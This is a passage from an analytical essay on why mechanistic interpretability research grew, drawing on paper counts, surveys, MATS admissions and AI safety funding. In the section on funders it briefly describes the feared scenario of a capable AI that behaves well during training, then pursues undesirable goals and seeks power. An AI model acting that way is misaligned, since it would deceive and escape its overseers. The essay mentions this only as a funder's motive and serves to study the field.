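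Research on the limitations of language models has also grown faster than language-model research as a whole. Kostikova and colleagues report that papers on these limitations increased 28-fold on arXiv between 2022 and early 2025, when they made up more than 30 per cent of language-model papers. The most common limitations were failures of reasoning, poor generalisation, hallucination (invented facts), bias and security. This growth gives the demand explanation some indirect support, since researchers who see a model fail may want to know why. But about half of the limitation papers discussed one or two limitations without making them the main subject, and even in a paper devoted to hallucination, researchers can measure how often a model invents facts without looking inside it.

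## Comparing with other interpretability research

If the language model boom made people want to understand these models, other ways of studying them should have grown roughly as much as mechanistic interpretability did. If mechanistic interpretability grew much faster, something particular to it must have helped, such as a successful method or a fashionable name.

Some interpretability research has little to do with language, such as the search for circuits in image models or work explaining the decisions of models that score loan applications. The boom should have affected this research less, so its growth gives an idea of how fast mechanistic interpretability might have grown without the boom.

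### Interpretability in NLP

NLP researchers were analysing language systems long before those systems were neural networks. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) traces diagnostic sets, collections of examples chosen to expose a particular strength or weakness, back to at least 1990. Neural networks were harder to analyse because nobody had written their rules. In 2018, researchers who analyse these networks held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, alongside EMNLP. The same autumn, Google presented BERT, a model anyone could download that turns text into lists of numbers for other software to use. So many researchers studied how it worked that the research became known as BERTology, which Rogers and colleagues surveyed in 2020.

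In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track, which received 95 submissions and accepted 29, according to ACL's *General Conference Statistics*. Authors submitted these papers in December 2019, about half a year before GPT-3. NLP researchers therefore wanted to see inside language models before either of the dates used here to mark the boom. But if the boom began with BERT, much of this early work was a response to it.

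Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP in 2020 and 160 in 2023. That is a rise of 78 per cent, the largest of any track that existed throughout the period. Their definition is broad and includes work on when models fail, so probably only a minority of these papers are mechanistic.

Their total also allows a rough test for a change after ChatGPT. They counted 477 papers over the four years, which leaves 227 for 2021 and 2022 together. If the number grew by the same percentage in both years, it grew by about 16.5 per cent a year, and the trend predicts 142 papers in 2023. The actual number was 1.12 times that, a difference of only 18 papers. The team counted papers from EMNLP's 2023 track on language modelling as interpretability, and the difference would disappear if 18 of them were about something else.

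Over the same three years, language-model papers at the 77 computer science conferences grew 3.5-fold and interpretability preprints grew 3.7-fold, while the NLP track grew 1.8-fold. Limited space at the two conferences probably explains some of the difference. OpenAccept's *Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL)* lists 710 main-conference papers in 2021 and 1,074 in 2023, a rise of 51 per cent. A track could therefore grow by about half without gaining any share of the conference, but it could grow much faster only by taking space from other subjects.

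Comparable figures for later years are scarce. The proceedings of ACL 2025 and EMNLP 2025 do not give accepted papers by track in their opening statistics. ACL accepted 1,699 papers for its main conference and EMNLP accepted 1,811. An unofficial breakdown of ACL 2025 puts interpretability and analysis at 6.4 per cent of the main track, which would be about 109 papers. Mosbach's team, which sorted about 7,000 papers into tracks, found a share of 6.8 per cent at the two conferences from 2020 to 2023. If the unofficial figure is right, NLP interpretability has grown at about the same rate as its conferences, while papers with the keyword "mechanistic interpretability" multiplied at the general machine-learning conferences.

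ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that reviews submissions to these conferences, now lists language modelling and interpretability as separate areas, which should prevent the confusion of 2023. But ACL 2026 also has a special theme on explainability. Its call for papers, *Main Conference*, invites theme papers on the internal workings of models and describes the theme as distinct from the interpretability track. Some papers that would have gone to the track will go to the theme, so counting the track alone would make the subject look smaller than it is.

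### Why NLP researchers value this work

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 members of the NLP community between March and June 2024, since growth figures don't show people's motives. Of those surveyed, 61 per cent did not work on interpretability and analysis themselves. All but five considered it important. When asked why, 90 per cent of respondents chose understanding what models can and can't do, 66 per cent explaining models to users, 59 per cent making models more trustworthy, and 50 per cent making them more capable.

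Most of these answers fit the explanation based on need. Curiosity came up in the written comments, where many respondents objected to judging the research by its usefulness. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

The demand doesn't seem to come mainly from building better models. In the survey, 31 per cent of respondents thought interpretability was not important for engineering large language models, the most negative result for any of the five subfields. For research on bias, 72 per cent thought it very important, and for research on reasoning, 63 per cent did. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research, but not that progress would have been impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its contribution to progress lower than other respondents did.

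Mosbach and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability in their data. By an automatic measure of influence, no interpretability paper had substantially influenced 28 of them. Researchers who write about large language models cite interpretability more than most. Among references from one ACL or EMNLP paper to another, 11.2 per cent of those in the large-language-model track went to interpretability papers, compared with 1.3 per cent in sentiment analysis. But most citations of influential interpretability papers only provide background, which takes an author very little effort.

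The survey is weak evidence that these motives made the field grow. Nobody asked the same people the same questions in 2019, so the motives may date back to BERTology, and a motive that hasn't changed can't explain an increase. Mowery and Rosenberg would say that the survey shows what people want, not that demand has shifted. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through mailing lists, social media and the team's own networks, and people who like interpretability were probably more willing to spend 12 minutes answering questions about it.

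### A worked example with interpretability papers

Calderon and Reichart sorted interpretability papers by method, so their data can be used to separate the growth of mechanistic research from that of NLP interpretability as a whole. They collected 14,676 candidates from Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. A language model then used the titles and abstracts to discard irrelevant papers and classify the remaining 2,009, with each question decided by the majority of three answers. One of the researchers also classified 100 papers by hand and chose the same method as the model 92 per cent of the time. Of the 2,009 papers, 1,495 are from NLP, and the rest are from fields such as medicine, neuroscience and the social sciences.

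Two of their definitions affect the results. Their years run from June to June, so "2024" means the twelve months up to June 2024, and ChatGPT's release falls in the middle of "2023". They also count a paper as using large language models if its abstract contains a word such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" or "Llama". The papers they count as not using them therefore include many studies of BERT and other small language models.

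By this measure, papers using large models rose from 2.5 per cent of NLP interpretability papers in 2022 to 27.6 per cent in 2023 and 66.7 per cent in 2024. Over 2023 and 2024 together, mechanistic interpretability made up 10.6 per cent of the papers without large models and 15.2 per cent of those with them. If these two percentages were the same in every year, the mechanistic share of all NLP interpretability papers was

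2022: 0.975 × 10.6% + 0.025 × 15.2% = 10.7%

2024: 0.333 × 10.6% + 0.667 × 15.2% = 13.7%

The mechanistic share of interpretability papers therefore grew by a factor of 1.28. Calderon and Reichart report that the number of interpretability papers doubled with the arrival of large language models. If that applies to NLP papers from 2022 to 2024, mechanistic papers grew by a factor of 2 × 1.28, or about 2.6. In logarithms, the doubling contributes 0.69 of the total 0.94, an accounting share of 74 per cent. About three-quarters of the mechanistic growth would then be common to all interpretability research in NLP, and about a quarter would be specific to mechanistic research.

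The same calculation for other methods gives a point of comparison for this extra growth. Feature attribution methods score how much each word of the input mattered to the output. Natural-language explanations are a model's written accounts of its own answer, including the reasoning steps it writes while reaching that answer.

| Method | Share of papers without large models | Share of papers with large models | Implied growth, 2022–2024 |
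|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 37.4% | 19.4% | 1.4-fold |
| Probing | 11.4% | 10.6% | 1.9-fold |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 10.6% | 15.2% | 2.6-fold |
| Natural-language explanations | 10.9% | 30.8% | 4.2-fold |

Mechanistic interpretability did better than probing, the most similar method, but natural-language explanations gained far more. Calderon and Reichart think this is probably because the new models are so good at generating text. Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain itself, although the explanation may not match what the model did. Because natural-language explanations also became much easier to produce, their growth is poor evidence of the effect of demand alone.

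#### Did NLP papers alone double?

Calderon and Reichart mention the doubling in a summary of trends both inside and outside NLP, so it may not hold for NLP alone. Their percentages make it possible to check. The eleven percentages for NLP papers without large models all fit a total of 350 papers, 37 of them mechanistic. Those for papers with large models fit a total of 396, including 60 mechanistic ones. Let x be the number of NLP papers in 2023 and y the number in 2024. The yearly percentages then give two equations:

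0.724x + 0.333y = 350

0.276x + 0.667y = 396

This calculation gives about 260 NLP papers in 2023 and 486 in 2024, a 1.9-fold increase. The same method gives an increase from about 75 to 200 for papers outside NLP. The combined total rose from about 335 to 686, which closely matches the reported doubling, though NLP alone also came close.

Over that one year, the mechanistic share rose only from 11.9 to 13.7 per cent. Mechanistic papers grew from 31 to 66, and the general growth of NLP interpretability accounts for 82 per cent of that increase. The number of NLP papers in 2022 can't be recovered from the percentages. If it was well below the 2023 figure, NLP papers more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. With 173 papers in 2022, for example, the total would have grown 2.8-fold and mechanistic papers 3.6-fold, and general growth would account for 81 per cent of the mechanistic growth instead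 of 74.

#### The other assumptions

Earlier papers give some support for applying the 2023 and 2024 percentages to 2022. Calderon and Reichart classed 167 NLP papers from the whole decade as mechanistic, so about 70 date from 2022 or earlier. That is 10.2 per cent of the roughly 690 papers from that period with a known method, close to the 10.7 per cent calculated for 2022.

A bigger problem is that the gap between 10.6 and 15.2 per cent could be due to chance. It is based on 97 mechanistic papers, and its 95 per cent interval runs from slightly below zero to about 9 percentage points. Mechanistic interpretability may therefore have only kept pace with other interpretability research in NLP.

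Even if the gap is real, large models may not be the reason for it. About four-fifths of the papers that use large models date from 2024, while more than half of those that don't date from 2023, so the two groups differ in age as well as in the models they use. Sparse autoencoders for language models arrived in autumn 2023, and any resulting rise in mechanistic papers would look like an effect of large models in this comparison. Calculating the percentages separately for each year would help to settle the question, and Calderon and Reichart have published the data needed to do this.

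The search could easily have missed papers that describe a circuit without using broader interpretability terms. Its queries combine terms such as "NLP" or "language models" with "interpretability", "explanation" or "transparency", and none of them contains "mechanistic", "circuit" or "sparse autoencoder". The data also end in June 2024, before the year in which interpretability preprints grew fastest. The extra growth of mechanistic research may well be larger than a quarter for 2025.

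The three-quarters is an accounting share, so it also doesn't measure how much growth would have happened without the boom, which affected all NLP interpretability. If the boom had doubled every kind of interpretability research and nothing else had had any effect, general growth would account for 100 per cent of the mechanistic increase, even though the boom had caused all of it. Comparing two groups that the boom affected equally cancels out its effect. The comparison can only show whether mechanistic interpretability had an additional advantage, and in NLP up to mid-2024 that advantage looks small.

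### Demand from outside NLP

The papers from outside NLP are a more direct test of the need explanation, because many are by people who use language models without building them. A doctor who relies on a model to help with a diagnosis has a stronger reason to want it explained than a researcher who studies it for its own sake. If this need drives mechanistic interpretability, some of the growth should come from fields that use the models.

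In fields outside NLP, the number of papers on explanations grew about 2.7-fold between 2023 and 2024, faster than in NLP, and the share using large models rose from 18.2 to 50.7 per cent. Judging from the percentages, only 7 of the 275 papers from those two years were mechanistic, and over the whole decade only 9 of 514 were. Of the papers outside NLP that used large models, 48.7 per cent used natural-language explanations.

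Calderon and Reichart conclude that people who don't develop models care less about a model's internal components. Patients and doctors want to know why a model reached a particular decision, and they can't learn that from a list of active attention heads. A neuroscientist may want to compare a model's representations with brain activity, but probing is enough for that. Calderon and Reichart also point out that researchers outside NLP favour methods with easy-to-use software, such as LIME. These researchers may avoid mechanistic methods because of their difficulty, even if they would like the results.

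Users' need for explanations did not lead users to do much mechanistic research themselves. It could still have had an indirect effect if it persuaded developers, regulators or funders to support such research. Khanbayov and Kurban's argument that use in medicine and law creates demand for mechanistic interpretability depends on such an indirect effect.

### Circuits in image models

Image models are a useful comparison because researchers can also look for circuits in them and apply sparse autoencoders to their activations. If mechanistic research on image models had grown as fast as that on language models, better methods or self-reinforcing growth would be a more likely cause of the field's growth than demand for understanding language models.

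No published count divides mechanistic papers in this way, so the evidence is indirect. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data for 2025, CVPR was probably one of the two conferences without any papers under the keyword "mechanistic interpretability". That would fit the demand explanation, but it could also have a simpler cause. Vision researchers may do similar work under other names, or people who study circuits in image models may prefer to submit to ICLR.

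A proper comparison would classify each mechanistic paper by whether it studies language models, image models, both or something else. Models that combine images with text need their own category because they are part of the language-model boom. Suppose language papers rose from 20 to 120 while image papers rose from 10 to 20. If language papers would also have doubled without the boom, there would have been 40 of them, so the boom would have tripled the number.

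This assumes that the boom had no effect on the image papers, which is unlikely because people and methods move between the two subjects. Olah's team gave up a successful line of research on images to work on language. Such moves reduce the number of image papers, which makes the boom's effect on language research look larger than it is. Methods developed for language models can also make research on image models easier, which increases the number of image papers and makes the boom's effect look smaller. The next table shows how much this matters, using the same observed counts.

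| What the boom did to image research | Image papers without the boom | Language papers without the boom | Boom's effect on language papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 3-fold |
| Drew away the authors of 10 papers | 30 | 60 | 2-fold |
| Provided the method for 10 papers | 10 | 20 | 6-fold |

Reading the papers can narrow this range. An image paper that relies on a method first developed for language models will normally cite the source. Publication records show which researchers moved from images to language, but not whether they would have stayed with images without the boom.

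Image research has had its own boom in diffusion models, which could have made people curious about image generators just as ChatGPT made them curious about language models. Older image classifiers are therefore a cleaner comparison, but fewer and fewer researchers have a reason to study them.

### Explainable AI before the boom

Explainable AI is the broader effort to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, and it includes work on models that handle images or tables of figures. It was growing quickly before GPT-3. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of scientific literature that groups papers by their citations. They searched for clusters with relevant keywords, read the titles of the main papers, and checked random samples. Two clusters contained mostly interpretability research. One had 3,521 papers, of which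 they judged 86 per cent relevant. The other had 1,483 papers, mainly on extracting decision rules from neural networks, of which they judged 79 per cent relevant. Together the clusters held about 4,200 relevant papers, though each percentage could be off by ten points.

Research in these clusters grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s. The most cited paper, from 2014, showed what happens inside networks that classify images. Toner and Acharya left out a cluster on NLP models because too little of it was clearly about interpretability, so language models can have contributed little to this growth.

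Two other well-known pressures on the field did not depend on large language models. The EU enacted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and some lawyers read parts of it as a right to an explanation of automated decisions. From 2017 to 2021, the Explainable AI programme at DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, paid research teams to develop more understandable systems.

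The GDPR's effect is easier to test than ChatGPT's because the GDPR is European law, so researchers can compare regions. Toner and Acharya found that the EU was a close second to the United States in interpretability, while China was far behind. In robustness, which aims to stop AI systems from failing when conditions change or somebody attacks them, Chinese research was growing rapidly alongside American research. They suggest that the prospect of a legal duty to explain decisions may have sped up European research. This is plausible, but European universities may already have been strong in interpretability before the law. If the law did have this effect, Europe's share should have risen after 2016, and by more in interpretability than in other areas of AI.

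A regional comparison of this kind is much harder for the boom because ChatGPT reached most of the world within months. Explainable AI can instead provide a rough baseline for how interpretability grows without the boom. Toner and Acharya's findings already show that interpretability could grow fast without large language models, but they don't provide the baseline, which would require counts from after 2020. The original clusters no longer exist in their map, so anyone extending the series would have to choose new ones and apply them to the earlier years too.

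Explainable AI is an imperfect baseline for three reasons. First, its growth has varied for its own reasons. If it slowed after 2021 because DARPA's programme had ended, the comparison would overstate the boom's effect on mechanistic interpretability. Second, the boom has affected explainable AI too. By mid-2024 half the text interpretability papers from outside NLP used large language models, so only research on images and tables is still a reasonable comparison. Third, large fields rarely grow by as high a percentage as small ones. Mechanistic interpretability could double with a few dozen more papers, while explainable AI would have needed thousands.

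Comparing fields at a similar age avoids the problem of size. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, is a good match. Two papers from 2014 and 2015 founded the subject. Toner and Acharya found almost no papers before 2014 in their robustness clusters, most of which concern adversarial examples. Growth was slow from about 2015 and very rapid from about 2017, and the clusters contained 6,154 papers by the time of the analysis. The number of mechanistic interpretability preprints began to grow much faster in 2024, four years after the first Circuits article. A field can therefore grow slowly for several years and then surge without a famous product to set it off.

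Adversarial examples are only one matching case, and they prove little because they are among the best-known successes in recent AI research. Plenty of topics get two good founding papers and never grow much. To find out how unusual the growth of mechanistic interpretability is, researchers would have to pick a large set of new topics by their founding papers, without knowing which ones later succeeded, and count how many grew rapidly within five years. They could then compare topics that concern language models with those that don't.

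## Tracing who entered, why, and who paid

Statements that people made on joining the field, and that funders made on paying for it, are better evidence of motive than paper counts, which can't show why anyone took up interpretability. Most of these statements are dated, so they can be compared with the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

### Newcomers who feared the models

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the mechanistic community came from outside NLP, and some of its members came from outside machine learning. Many were drawn by the argument that language models threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them better would reduce the danger. At many elite universities, student societies discuss existential risk and mechanistic interpretability over meals. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which has matched newcomers with experienced researchers since 2021, has been a key point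 of entry for people from outside machine learning.

People worried about dangerous AI long before GPT-3, but these newcomers were worried about language models in particular. Whether the boom brought them in depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose 100 people join the field in 2023, all because of existential risk. Sixty became worried only when they saw what language models could do. The other 40 were worried before 2020 and would have worked on AI safety without the boom, but only 10 of them would have chosen interpretability. The boom then accounts for 90 of the 100 entrants, including 30 who were already worried before 2020. If 35 of the 40 would have chosen interpretability regardless, the boom accounts for only 65.

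The early history of AI safety suggests that concern about dangerous AI did not by itself lead many people to interpretability. Around 2013, people with this concern mostly worked on philosophy or on the mathematics of idealised agents, which has little to do with any particular network. They had to believe that dangerous AI would be built from neural networks before it made sense to look inside one. GPT-3 helped persuade them, as did a decade of progress in image recognition and game playing, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

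Saphra and Wiegreffe don't say what proportion of newcomers had this motive. A publication record would show whether someone came from NLP, but not what they were afraid of.

### Reasons in researchers' own words

The best-known first-person accounts come from people who entered the field before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT can't have been their reason. In *Interpretability*, Olah (2021) asked for research that would let people reverse-engineer neural networks, so that auditors could catch unanticipated safety problems. That reason applies to image models as much as to language models. Paul Christiano, who cared about alignment but hadn't worked on interpretability, commented on the post that he was "very excited" about this kind of research. He thought it might provide compelling warnings about future risks, and noted that many existing ideas for building aligned AI relied on it.

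According to accounts by Amodei and by Elhage and colleagues, the team chose what to study because of language models, but the wish to do interpretability research came earlier.

People who joined after ChatGPT matter more for explaining the later growth, but they have written less about their reasons. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report what one such group, the 63 scholars who took part in MATS that winter, would most likely have done if the programme had not existed. Twenty-four per cent would have done alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent would have taken a job at a technology company unrelated to alignment. Another 13 per cent would have done alignment research with a mentor, so more than a third would have done alignment research anyway. The survey did not cover what they would have done if ChatGPT had not existed.

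Money does not seem to have been the main attraction. Alumni of earlier MATS cohorts said they would have taken part for an average of $2,160 a month, less than half the $4,800 that scholars received that winter, and 35 per cent would have done so unpaid. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that these answers exclude people who couldn't afford to take part at the going rate and therefore never became alumni.

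MATS also asked mentors to rate how committed their scholars were to reducing AI risks. The median score was 8 out of 10, and 85 per cent of scholars scored 6 or more. A score of 5 meant the scholar was partly motivated by the risk but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient.

MATS selected people for this motive, which weakens these scores as evidence. It told applicants that the ideal candidate wanted a career in AI safety to mitigate catastrophic risk. During the programme, scholars wrote a research plan marked out of 100, with 20 marks for describing a threat and 40 for explaining how their work would help. Someone who was just fascinated by language models therefore had good reason to write about catastrophe. Academic conferences may create the opposite pressure, so a researcher who fears extinction may write about trust and reliability in a conference paper.

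Hindsight distorts these accounts further. Someone who drifted into the field in 2021 may now remember GPT-3 as the turning point because later events made it look important. People may also date their decision to ChatGPT's release because it is easy to remember, even if they decided for another reason. Interviews will rarely include people who joined because of ChatGPT and left disappointed six months later. Alumni surveys have a similar problem. MATS (2026) warns that its survey was voluntary and attracted mainly engaged and successful alumni.

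Application forms are a better source because people write them before they know how things will turn out, and they also cover rejected applicants. Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had to describe their motivation. Researchers could classify a random sample of such statements from each year, without seeing the year or the outcome, and count how many mention a particular model, the use of AI in society, catastrophic risk or plain curiosity. Applicants will still write what they think the reader wants, but if the form stays the same, that bias should be fairly constant, so a change in the proportions would suggest that motives had changed.

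Interviews are more reliable when the questions concern facts. People asked why they joined the field may construct a story in hindsight. It is better to ask when they first ran an interpretability experiment, what they were working on in May 2020 and November 2022, and which other jobs or projects they turned down. Their publications, old emails and grant applications can confirm many of the answers.

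### Open Philanthropy's call before ChatGPT

Funders also explain their reasons, usually before they spend the money. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has long been the main philanthropic funder of AI safety. Asya Bergal posted its request for proposals, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*, on the forum LessWrong on 28 October 2021, thirteen months before ChatGPT's release. Researchers could apply until 10 January 2022 for up to $1 million over two years.

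The call was motivated by concern about future AI systems and had little to do with the current use of language models. Bergal and her colleague Nick Beckstead thought it plausible that later this century AI would do most productive work more cheaply than people. They feared that systems more capable than humans might acquire undesirable goals and seek power to pursue them. Such a system could behave well throughout its training and then pursue a different goal in unfamiliar circumstances. Open Philanthropy hoped that interpretability, one of four research directions in the call, would help uncover such failures in advance.

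The call did suggest two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, which anyone could download, and it offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. But that offer was mainly meant for two other research directions, training AI with human feedback and making AI truthful. For interpretability, the call asked for work on neural networks in general, especially methods that would work on larger ones.

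This call counts as demand by Mowery and Rosenberg's standard because a funder was offering to pay for research into understanding neural networks. ChatGPT can't have caused it, but GPT-3 may have contributed. The call came seventeen months after GPT-3 and focused on scenarios in which advanced AI consists of large neural networks, an assumption GPT-3 had made easier to accept. The motive was the older concern, but GPT-3 may have affected the timing, the size of the budget or both.

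The sums were modest. An early version of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives a total of $14,459,002, awarded in April 2022, which Open Philanthropy later revised to $15,700,072. The five recipients named under interpretability are David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse, all at universities in North America. Open Philanthropy does not say how much went to each research direction. If all 23 named recipients had received equal amounts, the five in interpretability would have received about $3.4 million in total. At the normal maximum of $1 million each, they would have received $5 million.

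Bau's funding also shows how an older programme can turn towards language models. After his 2022 grant, Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern University another $562,128 over two years, specifically for his research on interpreting large language models. Someone who counts only grants with "language model" in the title would miss the 2022 grant and date the funder's interest too late.

### Money after ChatGPT

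The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, gave at least $18.7 million to named AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The exchange and the fund both collapsed that November, the month ChatGPT came out. The number of interpretability preprints still rose by half in 2023, exactly in line with its earlier trend. Growth might have faltered if philanthropy from the safety community had been its main driver. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because other donors may have filled the gap and much of the research that appeared in 2023 had already been paid for.

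Governments then became major funders. A compilation of the field's history to June 2026, based on public announcements, puts AI safety grants at about $242 million in 2022 and 2023 combined, and about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, when most of the money came from governments and other new funders. The largest amounts include $159 million from Britain's AI safety institute, $74 million from ARIA (a British agency for ambitious research), and $36.5 million from Canada.

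The timing fits the demand explanation, but most of this money was not specifically for interpretability. The first period lasted two years and the second two and a half, so annual grants rose only 11 per cent, from about $121 million to $134 million, while the number of AI safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences multiplied. Grants alone can't explain that growth, though the compilation leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers.

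Estimates of the money for interpretability alone are very unreliable. The same compilation finds only about $1 million in grants for it, and concludes that scientific attention to interpretability runs 37 times ahead of its funding. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants make the $1 million figure hard to believe. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, have given millions for mechanistic research. The low figure may partly reflect how the compilation sorts grants. It lists Redwood Research under AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted. But Redwood received $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and that same year Wang and colleagues, several of them at Redwood, described their circuit in GPT-2 small. A proper total would require dividing such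 grants by project.

Company laboratories fund interpretability through salaries and computing power, which rarely appear in public totals. Their commitments can also be short-lived. OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superhuman AI ten months after announcing it. Announcements are therefore good evidence of demand at the time, but not of how much research followed. Annual counts of interpretability staff would be much better evidence, but the laboratories would have to release them.

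Venture investors have put about $268 million into AI safety companies, according to the compilation, which counts firms that work on security and testing as well as interpretability. Goodfire, Guide Labs and Tilde are among the newer interpretability companies. Investors expect a return, so they must believe that companies using language models will pay to understand those models. This makes their money more direct evidence of commercial need than a grant from someone worried about extinction. But their belief may be mistaken, and in a boom investors also back AI companies because other investors do. Revenue from customers would be stronger evidence of that need.

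These companies' founding dates also limit what investment can explain. Many of the new interpretability organisations were founded in 2024, after sparse autoencoders had provided a method to sell. Investment may have contributed to the growth in 2025, but it came too late to have caused the earlier growth, and it may itself have resulted from the research.

### Papers from outside the safety organisations

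The public tracker of AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS gives a rough idea of who does the research. Its makers searched each paper's author affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then had a language model check the matches. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 did. (The tracker counts 999 safety papers for that year, without NeurIPS, but 45 of the texts could not be retrieved.)

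| | 2019 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a tracked organisation or funder | 5 | 150 | 30-fold |
| Papers without one | 4 | 804 | 201-fold |
| All papers | 9 | 954 | 106-fold |

So 800 of the 945 additional papers, or 85 per cent, had no identified connection to the dedicated safety community. The growth rates are based on only a handful of papers from 2019, but the shift also appears in larger samples. The tracker found a connection in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers over the whole period. Excluding 2026, the share was a third (about 450 of 1,350), compared with 16 per cent in 2026. The tracker's makers think they missed about a tenth of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the number of connected papers in 2026 to about 167, but more than four-fifths would still be unconnected.

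The list is also fairly broad, since it includes Google DeepMind, whose researchers appear on 107 papers, OpenAI (74) and Anthropic (51). Open Philanthropy is by far the most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder, but it appears in only 120 papers, about 5 per cent of the total.

These figures fit broad demand. Most of the new papers came from researchers with no visible ties to the small community that had worried about AI for years. If that community had produced the growth alone, its organisations and funders should appear on most of the papers. Researchers outside it could have become interested in the safety of language models for the same reasons as everyone else.

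There are several other possible explanations:

- The list may be out of date. The compilation counts 24 organisations founded in 2024 alone, and a paper from a new group that isn't on the list counts as unconnected.
- People carry their training with them. A MATS scholar who starts a doctorate and publishes safety research two years later may no longer mention MATS, so the paper looks like the work of an outsider.
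- Established researchers, such as those who already studied the robustness of classifiers in 2019, may have started to describe the same kind of work as AI safety.
- Free models and software make it possible to do this research without a grant from a safety funder. Independent papers would then multiply even if interest stayed the same.
- The conferences accepted 4.4 times as many papers in the first part of 2026 as in all of 2019. This explains only a small part of a 201-fold increase.

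Researchers could test the second explanation by matching authors' names with past participants in training programmes. To test the third, they could look up what the unconnected authors published before 2022. This would distinguish people who had already worked on language models from those who had worked on image classifiers and from students publishing for the first time.

All this concerns AI safety as a whole, and interpretability may be different. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute much of the recent growth in interpretability to the mechanistic community, which has strong links to AI alignment. They wrote in 2024, before most of the papers in the tracker appeared, and they don't define that community by employer or funder, so both accounts could be right. The tracker's data are public, and repeating the calculation for its 657 interpretability papers would do much to settle the question.

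### Applications to MATS

MATS publishes figures for people who wanted to enter the field as well as those who did. Its admissions matter because it led 48 papers in the tracker, more than any other organisation. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the application figures from summer 2024 onwards, and Rocket and colleagues give the earlier one.

| Cohort | Applications | Interpretability's share of the programme |
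|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 44% of scholars' research |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 35% planned |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 23% of scholars |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | – |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | – |

MATS attracts more applicants for its summer cohorts than its winter ones, so it makes sense to compare cohorts from the same season. Applications tripled between the first and last winters and nearly doubled between the first and last summers. They cover all kinds of AI safety research, including governance, which MATS added as a regular subject only in 2024. The increase therefore shows growing interest in AI safety, but not necessarily in interpretability.

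Applying also became easier. For the winter of 2023–24, Neel Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on an open problem in mechanistic interpretability and submit their findings. By summer 2026, everyone began with a single central application, and only about 600 people reached the stage of applying to particular mentors. A form that takes an evening will attract people who would not have spent ten hours applying. Chatbots also make applications quicker to write, and MATS found signs that reviewers were marking down applicants whose text looked AI-generated.

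The number of places depended on money and mentors' time, not on the number of applicants. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS could not afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted. It had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 extra places. By summer 2026, some 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. When a programme turns away so many people, more money or more mentors will produce more researchers even if interest does not grow.

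MATS also shows how people already in the field helped it grow by funding and training newcomers. Rocket and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy and others for making the winter 2023–24 programme possible, and single out Tristan Hume, who directed donations through the funding platform Manifund. Hume and Nanda had co-written *Softmax Linear Units*, an early Anthropic paper from 2022 on making neurons easier to interpret. Nanda mentored 10 of the programme's 63 scholars, and interpretability became its largest subject.

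MATS then decided to take on fewer interpretability scholars and more people working on evaluations, which test what models can do, and on ways of overseeing and controlling AI. According to MATS's *Summer 2023*, mechanistic interpretability made up about a fifth of projects in that cohort. The following winter it featured in 37 per cent of scholars' talks, and interpretability of any kind featured in 52 per cent. The organisers estimated that AI safety had only about 500 technical researchers, so a programme with some 60 scholars could change the direction of the field.

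By January 2025 the number of interpretability scholars at MATS had fallen to 18, from about 28 the winter before and a planned 32 or so in summer 2024. MATS describes the change as a deliberate rebalancing. Interpretability researchers were the largest group of mentor applicants, with 24 of 87 applications, but MATS accepted only 7 of them (29 per cent), compared with half of the applicants from other areas. Of the 12 advisers who rated the applicants, 5 worked on mechanistic interpretability, so a lack of expertise doesn't explain the difference.

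Interest from would-be mentors was still strong, then, but an important part of the safety community wanted relatively less interpretability research just before the field's fastest recorded growth, a 2.6-fold rise in preprints in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the older safety concern being the main cause of that year's growth, unless the effect came after a long delay. Scholars from the larger 2024 cohorts could have published in 2025, but there were only about 60 of them, so even a separate preprint from each would have made up only 9 per cent of that year's 657. Their influence on other researchers could have had a larger effect, but in that case the smaller intake of 2025 should have slowed the field's growth in 2026.

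## Separating demand from easier supply

The language-model boom increased demand for mechanistic interpretability research by making people want to understand language models. It also made the research easier to supply by giving researchers models to study.

### What became easier, and when

When GPT-3 came out, its closest relative that outsiders could download was GPT-2. The table shows how their access to models and tools improved.

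| Date | What became available | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Examining every weight and activation of a GPT-style model |
| 2022 | TransformerLens, a free software library | Saving, changing or removing activations with a few lines of code |
| February and July 2023 | LLaMA and Llama 2, from Meta | Studying much larger models, including ones trained to chat |
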